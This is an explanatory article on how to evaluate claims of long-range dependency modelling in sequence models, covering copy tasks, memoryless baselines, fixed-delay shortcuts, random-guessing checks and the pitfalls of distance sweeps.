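# How to evaluate claims of long-range dependency modelling in sequence models: copy tasks, distance sweeps and what they can and cannot show

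## What a claim of long-range dependency says

A sequence model is a program that computes outputs from an ordered series of items, such as the words of a text or the bases of a strand of DNA. The series contains a long-range dependency if the right output at one point depends on an item much further back. This is the usual definition, given by Bengio, Simard and Frasconi (1994) in *Learning Long-Term Dependencies with Gradient Descent is Difficult*, where such dependencies are called "long-term". For example, a contract may name the tenant on its first page and mention only "the tenant" on page ninety, so identifying the person there requires the name from the first page. Bengio, Simard and Frasconi wrote that a system learning such tasks should store information for any length of time, resist irrelevant input in the meantime, and be trainable in reasonable time.

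People who say that a model "handles long context" may mean any of several things. Goomba Lab's *On the Tradeoffs of SSMs and Transformers* calls the phrase "horribly overloaded and ill-defined", and points out that advocates of two rival designs have each claimed that their design is better at long context. Both claims can be true only if the two sides mean different things by the phrase.

### Tokens, prediction and loss

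Language models work on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. *You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) uses a conversion of about 1.33 tokens per English word. At that rate, *The Great Gatsby* is about 64,000 tokens long.

At each position the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Training adjusts the model's weights (its internal numbers) to reduce the cross-entropy loss. For a single position, as Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, explain, this is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that did come next. A probability of 0.5 costs 0.69 and a probability of 0.01 costs 4.6, in natural logarithms. Over T positions the loss is the mean:

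$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \ldots, x_t)$$

A low mean loss is weak evidence that a model uses distant tokens. Suppose that one token in a thousand depends on something far back. If a model that ignores distant tokens has a loss of 4.6 on that token, and a perfect model has a loss of zero, the mean loss rises by only 0.0046. *Prediction with a Short Memory* (2016) proves a more general result about Markov models, which predict from a fixed number of recent tokens. Such a model can predict well on average on any source of data, provided that its memory grows with the amount of information the past carries about the future. This holds whether the dependencies in the data are short or very long.

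### How models carry information forward

A recurrent network processes tokens one at a time and keeps a state, a list of numbers that it updates at every step. State-space models are modern relatives of it. In the notation of Goomba Lab, the update is

$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t^{\top} h_t$$

where x is the incoming token (as numbers), h the state and y the output. The matrix A governs how much of the old state survives, B what the new token adds, and C what the output takes from the state. The state has the same size after ten tokens as after a million. Whatever the model will need later has to fit into it, and Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, accordingly argue that recurrent models are only as effective as their compression of the past.

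Full attention, the mechanism of the standard transformer, stores a key and a value for each token, both of them lists of numbers. To compute the output at a new position, it compares a query with all the stored keys, turns the comparisons into weights that sum to one, and takes the weighted average of the values. The store grows with every token because attention, in the words of Gu and Dao, "does not compress context at all". *A Survey of Deep Learning for Scientific Discovery* (2020) describes attention as providing shortcut connections to earlier tokens, so the network does not have to carry the important ones along. But a stored token may still get a weight near zero, because the total weight is divided among all the tokens in the input.

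Sliding-window attention works in the same way, except that each position can use only the W most recent tokens, including itself. This is a hard limit for a single layer. *A Critical Review of Recurrent Neural Networks for Sequence Learning* (2015) gives the example of a model with a window of five, which cannot be trained to report what came six steps ago.

Stacking layers extends the reach, because the first layer mixes W tokens into each vector that the second layer reads. Each layer therefore adds W − 1 positions, and L layers reach back L(W − 1). DeLise and Cromelin (2026) derive this figure in *Thinking Outside the Box* and call it a possible causal dependence, which does not guarantee what information arrives. According to *Effective Distillation to Hybrid xLSTM Architectures* (2026), the effective reach in practice grows much more slowly than L(W − 1) and favours recent tokens.

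Many current models mix these mechanisms. Belcak and colleagues list Gemma 4 31B, which interleaves 1,024-token window layers with full-attention layers, and Qwen 3.6 27B, which has three fixed-size-state layers for every full-attention layer. The model in *InfiX-V1* (2026) begins with a full-attention layer and adds another after every three sliding-window layers, so even the window layers receive input that has drawn on the whole text. Its developers found that swapping in window layers at that ratio made the model worse until they enlarged those layers, even though the path from distant tokens already existed.

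### Distance, load, total length and context window

Take the following input, and count each word and each full stop as one token.

> The code is K . Rain fell all day . The code is

The next token should be K. Nine tokens stand between the earlier K and the position where the model must reproduce it, so the distance is 9. The load is how much information must cross that distance. If the test writer drew the letter at random from eight letters, the load is 3 bits, and two such letters would make it 6 bits. The total length is 13 tokens.

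Adding a hundred tokens of other text before the first word raises the total length to 113 but leaves the distance at 9. Adding them after "Rain fell all day" instead raises the distance to 109 as well as the length to 113. Tokens between the source and the point of use are called filler. Filler that contains a plausible wrong answer, such as "The old code was M", is called a distractor.

Lengthening the filler in a test increases both the distance between the dependent items and the total input length, which alone may hurt performance. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports that models failed at problems in long inputs even when they had retrieved the evidence perfectly, and even when the padding was only whitespace.

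The context window is the largest input that a model accepts. It depends on the model and its serving set-up, not on what the test contains. Among the models that Belcak and colleagues tabulate, it ranges from 200,000 tokens for Claude Opus 4.5 to 1.05 million for GPT 5.6 Sol.

### Four claims

"This model handles long-range dependencies" can mean that the model accepts a long input, that it could carry information across that input, that it learns to do so in training, or that it uses distant information to perform better on real data. An invented model, Relay, illustrates how one of these can be true without the others. Relay has 12 layers of sliding-window attention with a window of 1,024 tokens, so it can reach back at most 12 × 1,023 = 12,276 tokens.

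**The model accepts a long input.** A single run shows that Relay takes in 100,000 tokens without an error. But if the code is 50,000 tokens back, no chain of layers connects it to the output, so Relay could not identify the letter, whatever its weights.

**It could carry the information.** Five layers are enough for the chain to span a distance of 5,000. Suppose an engineer works out by hand a set of weights that passes the letter along. Proofs about memory size and architecture are relevant to this claim, but they don't show which weights training will produce. Relay's developers train it on texts of at most 1,000 tokens, and at a distance of 5,000 it then gets the letter right one time in eight, which is no better than guessing.

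Real networks have failed in this way. Lin, Horne and colleagues recall in *Learning long-term dependencies is not as difficult with NARX networks* that recurrent networks are in principle as powerful as any computer, yet researchers had trouble getting them to learn even small finite-state machines from examples. In *Hierarchical Recurrent Neural Networks for Long-Term Dependencies*, El Hihi and Bengio tested a network for which they knew a perfect set of weights existed, but they had trouble finding those weights by training as the sequences grew longer.

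Bengio and colleagues illustrated the difficulty of learning long-range dependencies with a single neuron, whose activation at each step is tanh(w·x + h), where x is its previous activation and h the new input. With w = 1.25 and no input, the neuron has two resting values, +0.710 and −0.710. Small noise cannot push it from one to the other, so it can hold one bit indefinitely. Training, however, depends on how a small change at an early step would alter the final output. Near a resting value, each step multiplies that effect by 1.25 × (1 − 0.710²), about 0.62, so after 20 steps only 0.00007 of it remains. The stability that protects the bit therefore also removes the signal the network needs to learn to store it. This is the vanishing gradient problem. Full attention largely avoids it because, as *State-Space Modeling in Long Sequence Processing* (2024) notes, it connects any two tokens directly.

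**It learns to carry the information.** Relay's developers now train it on thousands of code sentences with long filler, and it names the letter 99% of the time at a distance of 5,000. Evidence on this claim can come from copy tasks (in which a model must reproduce a string after a gap), distance sweeps, recall tasks and the suites on which researchers train models from scratch. For models that are already trained, it can also come from needle tests, in which the model must find a fact hidden in a long text. None of this shows what Relay does with a novel. When its developers delete all but the last 1,000 tokens of the novel before each prediction, the mean loss stays at 2.90.

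**The model uses distant information on real data and performs better because of it.** Evidence for this claim comes from removing distant context and from tests on real documents and long tasks. The claim has two parts because a model can use distant text without benefiting from it. In that case, removing the text changes the model's predictions but doesn't make them worse.

Ordinary benchmark scores are weak evidence for either half of the claim. In *Sliding-window beats linear attention*, Jolicoeur-Martineau, Cameron and colleagues (2026) limited every layer of Llama-3.1-8B to the first four tokens and the 60 most recent, without retraining. The average over six standard benchmarks fell only from 72.5 to 71.8, but the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems for which the model must write out its solution, fell from 50.8 to 2.7. The layers could still relay information from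 outside the window, so the change did not completely remove the influence of distant text. But it shows that a model can lose most of its direct access to earlier tokens and keep nearly all of its average score on the six benchmarks.

A task with a large input does not necessarily need a long context. Belcak and colleagues compared placing the whole text of long documents in a model's context with giving the model the documents as files it could read piece by piece. Across seven benchmarks, GPT 5.6 Sol scored 1.0 to 30.9 points higher with the files, and Claude Opus 4.5 ranged from 0.4 points lower to 40.0 points higher.

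A model that gains from information at some distance must be able to accept the input and carry that information, so evidence of the gain is also evidence that the model can do both at that distance and load. But a model may be able to do both without gaining from the information.

### Baselines and controls

Whether 80% is a good score on a memory test depends on what a model with no memory could score.

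The chance level is the score of a model that guesses the answer without any information from the source. If the answer is one of eight letters, the chance level is 12.5%. The memoryless baseline is the best score a model can get on the task without remembering anything, and it can be far higher than chance. Suppose the model must write out "The code is K ." and the test scores all five tokens. Four of them never change, so a model with no memory gets those right, guesses the letter, and averages (4 + 0.125) / 5, or 82.5%. Arjovsky, Shah and Bengio (2016) worked out a memoryless baseline for the copy task in *Unitary Evolution Recurrent Neural Networks*.

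Controls are extra runs that check the test itself. A positive control uses a system known to be able to do the task. If it fails, the wording of the question or the scoring may be at fault. A negative control removes the distant information from the system or the input. If the score is still above chance, the answer is leaking in from another source.

DeLise and Cromelin placed a secret code in a text, followed it with neutral filler, and had five models choose among four candidate answers, so chance was 25%. The models scored near 100% when they had the whole prompt, but averaged 24.4% when they had only the last 512 tokens and the code was just outside them.

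In the intermediate condition, which was the one of interest, the models processed the text in order and kept the stored keys and values of the latest 512 tokens, some of which they had computed while the code was still in reach. Once the code's own entry was out of reach, Mistral 7B still chose correctly in 97% of 100 trials, and Muse Glimmer 30B in all of them. Leakage can't explain that, given the 24.4%, so later tokens must have carried the code forward. Qwen2.5 0.5B chose correctly in 32%, which is hard to tell from guessing with 100 trials. All five models had a possible path for carrying information forward, and the two that used it best have sliding windows in their published designs. DeLise and Cromelin treat that as a reason to test whether training with windows teaches models to relay information this way, which seems about right because the five models differ in many other ways.

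## The copy task: design, scoring and shortcuts

In a copy task, a model reads a short string of random symbols, then a long stretch of filler, and must then write out the string. Because the string is random, the model can't work it out from the filler or from general knowledge, so it has to use information from before the filler. The experimenter can make the filler any length and generate as many training examples as needed. Recurrent-network researchers have relied on the task since the 1990s, and *Temporal Rank in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) describes it as still widely used. But its results are easy to misread, partly because of how people score it and partly because some networks solve it by exploiting its exact timing.

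### The standard version

Arjovsky and colleagues set out the version that later papers usually follow. The input has T + 20 positions. The first ten hold symbols drawn at random from an alphabet of eight. Then come T − 1 blanks, a signal that the answer is due, and ten more blanks. The correct output is T + 10 blanks followed by the ten symbols in their original order. Here is a smaller example with three symbols and T = 5, where a dot is a blank and the exclamation mark is the signal:

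```
input    B F A . . . . ! . . .
output   . . . . . . . . B F A
```

In the full version, the model must output each symbol T + 10 steps after reading it, so the distance is the same for all ten. The load is 30 bits, as *Depth Enables Long-Term Memory for Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) points out. The same paper tested the longest delay a network could manage in one experiment and the largest number of bits in another, and deeper networks did better in both. *CogScale* (2026), a benchmark for sequence models, scales string length, delay and vocabulary, and adds a selective version in which the model must copy only marked tokens.

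### What a model scores without memory

A network that has lost the string can still get most of the output right, because most of the output is blank. The best such network predicts a blank with certainty for the first T + 10 steps, which costs nothing, since −ln 1 = 0. At each of the last ten steps it gives every symbol a probability of 1/8. The symbols are equally likely, so any less even spread would cost more on average. Each of those steps costs ln 8, about 2.08, and the mean over the whole sequence is

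$$\text{memoryless loss} = \frac{10 \ln 8}{T + 20} \approx \frac{20.8}{T + 20}$$

| T | Memoryless loss | Accuracy over all positions | Accuracy on the last ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.173 | 92.7% | 12.5% |
| 500 | 0.040 | 98.3% | 12.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.020 | 99.1% | 12.5% |
| 2,000 | 0.010 | 99.6% | 12.5% |

The network in the bottom row is no better than the one in the top row. Its loss is 17 times lower only because the average includes more blanks alongside the same ten guesses. A plot of this loss against T would make the model seem to improve with distance.

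A raw loss is therefore hard to interpret without the memoryless baseline for the same T. A network with a loss of 0.010 has recovered about half of the information in the string at T = 1000 but none of it at T = 2000, provided that it gets the blanks right. Dividing the loss by that baseline makes results comparable across delays.

The word "memoryless" is slightly misleading here. The last ten inputs are blanks, like those in the delay, so a network with no memory couldn't tell when to stop predicting blanks unless it received the position as an input. Without either, its best possible loss at T = 1000 would be about 0.075. A recurrent network that reaches 0.020 has already learned when to give the answer, but not what the answer is.

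### Token accuracy and exact match

Accuracy over all positions has the same defect as the raw loss. At T = 1000, a model that guesses all ten symbols still gets 1,010 blanks and an average of 1.25 symbols right, for an accuracy of 99.1% over 1,020 positions. Scoring only the positions where the string should appear fixes this.

Even on those positions, two common scoring methods can give very different results. Token accuracy is the share of tokens that are right, while exact match counts a string only if all its tokens are right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and its errors are independent, its exact match on n tokens is pⁿ. With p = 0.999, that is 99% for ten tokens and 37% for 1,000. Exact match therefore falls as strings get longer even if the model is just as reliable on each token, and a reader could easily mistake this drop for a memory limit.

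In practice, errors often cluster, because a model that skips one symbol may be out of step for the rest of the string. If a model gets every token wrong in one string out of a thousand and copies the others perfectly, its token accuracy and exact match are both 99.9%, even on strings of 1,000 tokens. Converting one score into the other therefore requires knowing how the errors are distributed.

Exact match is useful because guessing almost never succeeds. With a string of ten symbols drawn from an alphabet of eight, the chance is about one in a billion. But a model that gets nine of the ten symbols right scores zero, the same as a model that guesses. Papers should report both exact match and per-symbol accuracy, along with the length of the string.

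### Who solved it

Much of the early work compared new designs with the long short-term memory network (LSTM), a recurrent network whose gates are learned multipliers between 0 and 1 that control how much each memory cell keeps, takes in and passes on. Arjovsky and colleagues compared it with a unitary network, whose recurrent matrix can rotate the state but never changes its length, so repeated multiplication doesn't make information fade or blow up. Both networks had about 6,500 parameters, and the delay T was 100, 200, 300 or 500. The unitary network solved the task at all four delays after little training, while the LSTM beat the memoryless baseline only at 100.

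To reduce computation, that unitary network used a matrix that was the product of a few simple ones. In *Full-Capacity Unitary Recurrent Neural Networks*, Wisdom, Powers and colleagues (2016) proved that such a product can't represent every unitary matrix once the size exceeds 7 × 7, and trained a network without the restriction. At T = 1000 it reached a loss of zero after about 2,000 training iterations. At T = 2000 its loss stayed near the memoryless baseline for about 5,000 iterations and then dropped to zero. The LSTM and the restricted unitary network, with about the same number of parameters, never beat the memoryless baselines of 0.020 at T = 1000 and 0.010 at T = 2000. Anyone who had stopped the unrestricted network's T = 2000 run after 4,000 iterations would have recorded a failure.

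The LSTM's poor results are also partly due to how people initialized its forget gate, which multiplies each cell's content at every step. Experimenters often start the gate's bias at 1, which makes the multiplier about 0.73 and leaves a fraction of about 10⁻⁶⁸ of the original content after 500 steps. Tallec and Ollivier (2018), in *Can recurrent neural networks warp time?*, instead chose starting biases to suit a range of delays. A multiplier of 0.998, for example, leaves 37% after 500 steps. With these biases, the LSTM no longer got stuck at the memoryless loss at either T = 500 or T = 2000.

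However, Tallec and Ollivier set the range of delays from T itself, which gave the network a time scale it would otherwise have had to learn. *Slower is Better* (2021) reports that an LSTM with these starting biases generalised well to delays longer than those in training but had trouble with shorter ones, which an ordinary LSTM handled better.

Results for the ordinary LSTM also conflict. *The unreasonable effectiveness of the forget gate* (2018) found that it only matched the memoryless baseline at T = 500, as Arjovsky and colleagues had. Tallec and Ollivier's LSTM did better, which they attributed to a slightly larger network, longer training and the bias of 1. In *Recurrent Orthogonal Networks and Long-Memory Tasks*, Henaff, Szlam and LeCun (2016) report that theirs had difficulty beating the baseline but eventually solved the task. Success on the copy task is good evidence that a model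 can learn to retain that much information over that delay, but failure is much weaker evidence that it can't, since it may only reflect the settings and the length of training.

### A solution that works like a clock

Henaff and colleagues went on to work out by hand how a very simple network could solve the task. Their network has no gates, and for this task it is entirely linear:

$$h_t = U x_t + V h_{t-1}, \qquad y_t = W h_t$$

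The matrix U gives each symbol its own random vector, so reading a symbol adds that vector to the state h. The matrix V then rotates the state at every step. It divides the coordinates into pairs and turns pair j by a fixed angle of

$$\theta_j = \frac{2\pi\, l_j}{T + S}$$

where S is the length of the string and each l is a whole number chosen at random. After T + S steps, pair j has made exactly l full turns and is back where it started. This holds for every pair, whatever its speed.

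Suppose T + S is 12, and picture three clock hands that advance by 1/12, 3/12 and 4/12 of a turn at each step. After five steps they are at 5/12, 3/12 and 8/12 of a turn. After twelve steps all three are back where they started.

Each symbol is due as output exactly T + S steps after it was input. At that step its vector has returned to its original orientation, so it matches when W compares the state with each symbol's vector. The other symbols entered at different times, so their vectors are still scrambled and contribute only noise. The squared size of this noise is roughly (S − 1)/d, where d is the number of pairs. For ten symbols and 128 pairs, that is about 0.07, compared with 1 for the matching symbol. One step later the second symbol's vector returns to its original orientation, and so on through the string.

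The design needs one more coordinate to keep the output blank until the signal arrives. This coordinate decreases by 1 with every blank and increases by T + S + 1 at the signal.

The weights therefore contain the delay in two places. If the signal came one step early, no vector would be in position when the first answer was due. The first symbol would come out when the second was due, and the rest would also be one step late. The network would get nearly every symbol wrong even though its state still held all of them.

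Training seems to produce something close to this solution. A random orthogonal matrix (the real-valued counterpart of a unitary one) is, in the right coordinates, already a set of rotations at various speeds, so training only has to adjust the speeds slightly. When Henaff and colleagues started a linear network of 80 units from such a matrix, it solved the copy task almost immediately. The same network never solved the task when started from the identity matrix, which leaves the state unchanged. Henaff and colleagues think the unitary network succeeds for the same reason as the one started from a random orthogonal matrix.

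In *Associative Long Short-Term Memory*, Danihelka, Wayne and colleagues (2016) showed that a network can solve the standard copy task with a delay of 100 without training its recurrent weights. Its recurrent matrix was a fixed random permutation, which shuffles the numbers in the state in the same way at every step. They trained only the input and output weights of the network, which had 5,642 parameters in total. It solved the task quickly, and they concluded that this version was too easy.

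### The adding problem

The adding problem usually appears in the same papers as the copy task. The model reads T random numbers between 0 and 1, two of which are marked, and must output the sum of those two at the end. A model with no memory does best by always answering 1, the average sum. Its mean squared error is the variance of the sum of two such numbers, 1/12 + 1/12, or 0.167.

Henaff and colleagues solved this one by hand too, with a state that consists of a single number:

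$$h_t = h_{t-1} + \max(0,\ \text{number} + \text{marker} - 1)$$

The marker is 1 for the two chosen numbers and 0 for the rest. The bracket gives zero for an unmarked number, because the number is at most 1, and gives the number itself for a marked one. With 0.3 marked, 0.8 unmarked and 0.5 marked, the state goes from 0.3 to 0.3 to 0.8. The recurrent matrix here is the identity, so the state has to stay the same between the two marked numbers, whereas the copy task required constant rotation.

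As expected, the network that started from the identity learned to add efficiently with T at 200, 400 and 750, while the one that started from a random orthogonal matrix took a very long time or never learned. On the copy task, the results were reversed. If only one of these tasks had been run, either network could have appeared to be the one with long-range memory, depending on the task chosen. *Temporal Rank in Recurrent Neural Networks* reports both tasks at lengths of 100 and 250. An orthogonal network again failed to beat the baseline on adding, while the paper's own design, a "shift" network, solved both tasks.

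A network can beat the baseline on the adding problem without solving it. At T = 750, the LSTM of Arjovsky and colleagues had an error clearly below the baseline of 0.167 but not close to zero. Its answers had a correlation of 0.991 with the first marked number alone, compared with about 0.71 for a network that adds correctly. It had learned to store the first number and more or less ignore the second. A network that does this perfectly, and adds the average value of 0.5 for the second, has an error of 0.083, half the baseline.

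Oddly, the LSTM kept the more distant number. In this version of the problem, the first marked number is always in the first half of the sequence and the second is always in the second half, possibly right before the end. Arjovsky and colleagues suggest that the network's state had saturated and could take in nothing new. If so, the weakness had little to do with distance, and a score averaged over both numbers would not have revealed it.

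### What happens when the delay varies

A network can't rely on a clock of fixed period if the delay varies between examples. Henaff and colleagues tested this by placing the signal at a random position, with delays of at most 100, much shorter than in their other experiments. None of their linear networks beat the baseline, including one with a pooling step at the output that had enabled it to handle both the fixed copy task and the adding problem. The LSTM, which had struggled on the fixed copy task, learned the variable one, though slowly.

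This is the most useful result on the copy task, because a small change to the test reversed the ranking. Henaff and colleagues call it "a classic example" of a benchmark detail that favours one model. The unitary networks in the earlier tests did carry 30 bits across 500 or 2,000 steps, and the clock doesn't change that. But the evidence doesn't show that they could produce the string on demand, which is closer to what people usually mean by memory.

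Varying the string length S can also disrupt a network that relies on fixed timing, because the delay between reading a symbol and producing it is T + S. When Danihelka and colleagues varied the length from one to ten characters, the unitary network learned much more slowly than it had with the length fixed at ten. Their own network, an LSTM with an added associative memory, learned almost as fast as before. They suspected that a "pause gate", which freezes the state once the string ends, would solve the unitary network's problem by restoring fixed timing.

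Later work has used the variable version. Tallec and Ollivier found that their starting biases made no difference with delays up to 500, where the ordinary LSTM also did well, but made a large difference with delays up to 1,000. *Spontaneous symmetry breaking and Goldstone modes for deep information propagation* (2026) draws a new delay for every example so that the model must respond to the signal rather than rely on a fixed output time.

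Variable delays matter most when testing designs with a delay built in. *DSSMs* (Qian, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a state-space model in which each channel also receives a copy of its own state from some number of steps earlier. The model learns that number, but the paper suggests starting from a suitable value when the task's delay is known. This is sensible engineering, but on a fixed-delay copy task it would give the model the distance before training began.

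### Counting steps

Gated networks can also exploit fixed timing. In *LSTMs Exploit Linguistic Attributes of Data*, Liu, Levy and colleagues (2018) trained LSTMs to read a sequence and name its middle token. All sequences within each experiment had the same length, so a network could find the middle by counting.

They then looked inside an LSTM with 100 units that did this perfectly on sequences of 300 tokens. A linear formula applied to its memory cells predicted the current step number almost exactly, with an R² of 0.998 (1 would be perfect). Two units rose steadily up to the middle token and then fell to nearly zero. A correlation like this doesn't prove that the network used the step count, but the drop at exactly the right token is hard to explain otherwise. The network did hold the token for the remaining 150 steps, but the test couldn't show whether it would recognise an important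 token that turned up at an unexpected time.

The same experiments show how much a network's reach depends on its training data. LSTMs trained on tokens drawn evenly from a vocabulary of 10,000 could only handle sequences of up to 10 tokens, even with 800 units. When trained on English text, an LSTM with 50 units was perfect up to 160 tokens, and larger ones up to 300. Liu and colleagues tested all of them on random sequences of rare words, so the networks trained on English couldn't have succeeded by guessing common ones. It is still unclear why language helps. They guess that it offers partial ways of reducing the loss, which lead the network towards the real solution, whereas only true recall reduces the loss when tokens are drawn evenly.

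*Efficient Sparse Selective-Update RNNs for Long-Range Sequence Modeling* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives each neuron a switch that either updates its value or leaves it unchanged. The paper presents this as a way to preserve memory while the input contains nothing new. At T = 5000, networks with the switches learned the copy task faster and reached a lower loss than networks without them. But by default the switches follow a learned schedule that depends only on the step number, not on the input. In a fixed-delay copy task the informative steps are always the same, so such a schedule works just as well as a mechanism that responds to information in the input. Telling the two apart would require variable delays.

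### Does copying predict anything else?

The networks that did best at copying did not always do best on other tasks. Arjovsky and colleagues found that their unitary network beat an LSTM at copying, and they also tested both on classifying handwritten digits from 784 pixels, read one at a time. With the pixels in their normal order, the LSTM scored 98.2% and the unitary network 95.1%. After a fixed shuffle, which separates neighbouring pixels and so creates longer dependencies, the unitary network scored 91.4% and the LSTM 88%.

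Danihelka and colleagues used a task closer to real text, in which a network reads nested tags and must predict the name in each closing tag. Unitary networks did badly even with 1,024 units. Danihelka and colleagues attribute this to the lack of a forget gate, since a continuous stream of text requires a network to discard old names as well as keep current ones. The standard copy task never requires forgetting because each example contains one string, all of it matters, and nothing comes afterwards.

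### Random weight guessing

Twenty years before the permutation network, *LSTM Can Solve Hard Long Time Lag Problems* showed with a cruder experiment that a long delay does not make a test hard. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber took tasks that researchers were then using to promote new training methods for recurrent networks, and tried random weights on each until a network worked. They called a task trivial if this solved it quickly, and several of the standard benchmarks were trivial.

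The latch problem, in which a network must hold one bit through hundreds of noisy steps, is the most striking example of a task that random guessing can solve. The network is a single tanh neuron, like the one Bengio and colleagues used to illustrate why such storage is hard to learn. Its three adjustable parameters are the recurrent weight and a starting input for each of two classes. Bengio and colleagues had reported 1,600 trials with several methods. Schmidhuber, Hochreiter and Bengio (1999), in *Evaluating Benchmark Problems by Random Guessing*, needed six guesses on average. They drew each parameter from between −100 and 100. In that range, getting the three signs right is almost enough, and there are only eight combinations of signs. A variant with fixed inputs took 22 guesses.

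These tests were easy, even though the sequences were 500 to 600 steps long, because the network had little to store and many settings of its weights would store it.

Guessing quickly becomes less effective when a task requires more than storage. In the 2-sequence problem, the opening elements of a noisy sequence determine its class. With one informative element, guessing took 718 or 1,247 attempts, depending on the network, and Hochreiter and Schmidhuber compared this with published figures of 6,400 and 2,900. According to the 1999 chapter, however, Bengio and colleagues had used three informative elements, and with three, guessing took about 68,000 attempts. The published methods therefore needed far fewer trials than guessing on the harder version, although each guess took little computation. Noise also made guessing harder on the parity problem, where the network must determine whether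 a sequence contains an odd or even number of ones, raising the average from 2,906 guesses to 41,400.

Yoshua Bengio co-authored both the original benchmarks and the chapter that criticised them, so the chapter's advice has some authority. Schmidhuber and colleagues recommend routinely running random guessing alongside any new method for long delays, and designing tasks on which guessing fails. They suggest inputs and outputs that are real-valued or spread over many units, because these require either many weights or precise ones. They add that a task guessing can solve on one architecture may still be a fair test of another.

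The adding problem was Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's own example of a task that meets this standard. Guessing did not solve it in reasonable time. With sequences of at least 1,000 steps, their LSTM learned the task after 853,000 training examples on average, then made one error in 2,560 test sequences. They placed both marked numbers in the first half of the sequence, which makes their version stricter than the later one, where the second number could come just before the end.

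The fixed-delay copy task would probably pass the guessing test too, since a random set of several thousand weights is very unlikely to reproduce a 30-bit string. But a network can reproduce the string if its recurrent weights are a random permutation and only its input and output weights are trained. An easy further check is therefore to freeze the recurrent weights at random values, train only the rest, and see how much of the score remains.

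## Distance sweeps: how to build one and how to read it

A distance sweep repeats the same test at several distances and records the score at each. It can be wrong to conclude from a falling curve that the model loses information over longer gaps, or from a flat curve that it doesn't, though people usually read the curves this way.

Li (2025), in *Pointer*, describes a model in which each position chooses, in every layer, a single other position to read from. The abstract puts its accuracy on copy tasks above 95% at distances up to 2,048 tokens. Li's model card for *Pointer*, which documents the results of the research paper, has very different figures under the caption "Consistent accuracy across increasing distances":

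| Distance | 512 | 1,024 | 1,536 | 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointer | 4.38% | 5.50% | 5.38% | 5.25% |
| Ordinary transformer | 5.38% | 4.25% | 4.88% | 4.75% |

The accuracy is consistent because both models seem to be guessing. The training loss ended at 2.99. A model that gives each of 20 symbols the same probability has a loss of ln 20, or 2.996, and is right 5% of the time. The eight scores average 4.97% and vary no more than guesses would. Each score matches a whole number of correct symbols out of 800 (4.38% is 35 out of 800, for example). Accuracy over 800 guesses, each with a 5% chance of being right, has a standard deviation of 0.77 percentage points, and no score is more than 0.75 points from 5%.

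The alphabet size of 20 is an inference from the loss and accuracy. With 100 symbols, guessing would score 1% with a loss of 4.61, so both models would have learned to narrow each answer to about 20 candidates but got no further at any distance, which would be much stranger. Li takes the fall in loss from 3.13 to 2.99 as a sign of effective learning, but learning to guess evenly among 20 symbols would produce the same fall, because slightly uneven guesses have a loss a little above ln 20.

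Li's article also has a table for this test, with accuracies from 94.25% to 99.38%. Each figure is a whole number of percentage points above the matching one in the model card (98.38% against 4.38%, for instance), and Li doesn't explain the discrepancy. Two separate runs would be very unlikely to produce the same decimals in all eight scores. The loss of 2.99 fits the model card's lower accuracies, since a model that was right 95% of the time would normally have a far lower loss.

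The ordinary transformer should have served as a positive control, because transformers can learn to copy. *Repeat After Me* (2024) trained them on strings of up to 300 characters and found that they learned much faster than models with a fixed-size state. Since Li's transformer failed too, the table doesn't show that Pointer can't copy. Too little training or a bug in the test could have produced the same scores. Early mistakes can't have caused later ones, because Li scored the models with teacher forcing, which gives the model the correct previous symbols whatever it predicted.

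Li also reports how far back the pointers reached, which was 47 to 58 tokens on average in the first three layers and up to 483 in the last three. Even the longest hop is shorter than the shortest distance in the test, so a symbol could cross that distance only through a chain of hops. Long hops are also easy to get, since pointers chosen at random from all earlier positions in a 2,048-token input would hop about 512 tokens on average. The length of a hop shows where the model read from, but not what information it took from there or whether the output depended on it. Finding that out would require changing the distant symbol and checking whether the output changes, which it probably wouldn't with accuracy at 5%.

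### Floors and ceilings

For a flat curve to be evidence that distance doesn't matter, it must lie well above chance and clearly below a perfect score. At chance, a longer distance can't lower the score any further. Near 100%, the model may retain the information less well as distance grows, but still well enough to answer correctly.

DiPietro, Rupprecht and colleagues (2017), in *Analyzing and Exploiting NARX Recurrent Neural Networks for Long-Term Dependencies*, found a floor effect when they tested a Clockwork network, a recurrent network whose groups of units update at different fixed rates. They tested copying at delays of 50, 100, 200 and 400, and expected the network to fail at the long ones, but it also failed at 50. They suspected that its fastest group, with only 32 units, was too small, so they enlarged the whole network to 1,024 units, which gave it ten times as many parameters.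 It then solved the task at 50 and failed at every longer delay. The original network's failure at every delay had hidden this effect of distance.

An easy precaution is to include a distance of zero, because a failure there can't be caused by distance. *On the Long-Term Memory of Deep Recurrent Networks* (2017) does this for the copy task, and marks a network as "Failed" if it can't reproduce the string with no delay.

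The floor can also mislead people trying to identify which parts of a model carry information over long distances. *Timesteps of Mamba Align with Human Reading Times* (2026) switched off the state-space component of one Mamba layer at a time and tested whether the model could still find a passkey hidden among repeated noise sentences. With that component off in layer 0 or layer 17, accuracy was 0% even when the whole input was only 600 tokens. Those layers may carry long-distance information, but the paper rightly cautions that they may simply be needed to process any text.

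Scores on copy tasks often reach the ceiling because the load is usually so small. *On the Long-Term Memory of Deep Recurrent Networks* points out that even shallow recurrent networks had solved the usual 30-bit version at delays of 1,000 or more. If two designs both score 100% at every delay, the sweep hasn't shown that they are equally good. The load or the delay has to increase until at least one of them starts to fail.

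### What else changes with distance

The easiest way to increase the distance is to put the source near the start and the question at the end, then add more filler between them. *Timesteps of Mamba Align with Human Reading Times* uses this layout and repeats the noise sentences until the input reaches the chosen length, so distance and total length increase together.

To keep the total length fixed, the experimenter can move filler from in front of the source to behind it. But that moves the source towards the start of the input. With the question at the end,

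$$\text{total length} = \text{tokens before the source} + \text{source} + \text{distance}$$

so for a source of given size it is impossible to change the distance and nothing else. Either the total length or the source's position must change too.

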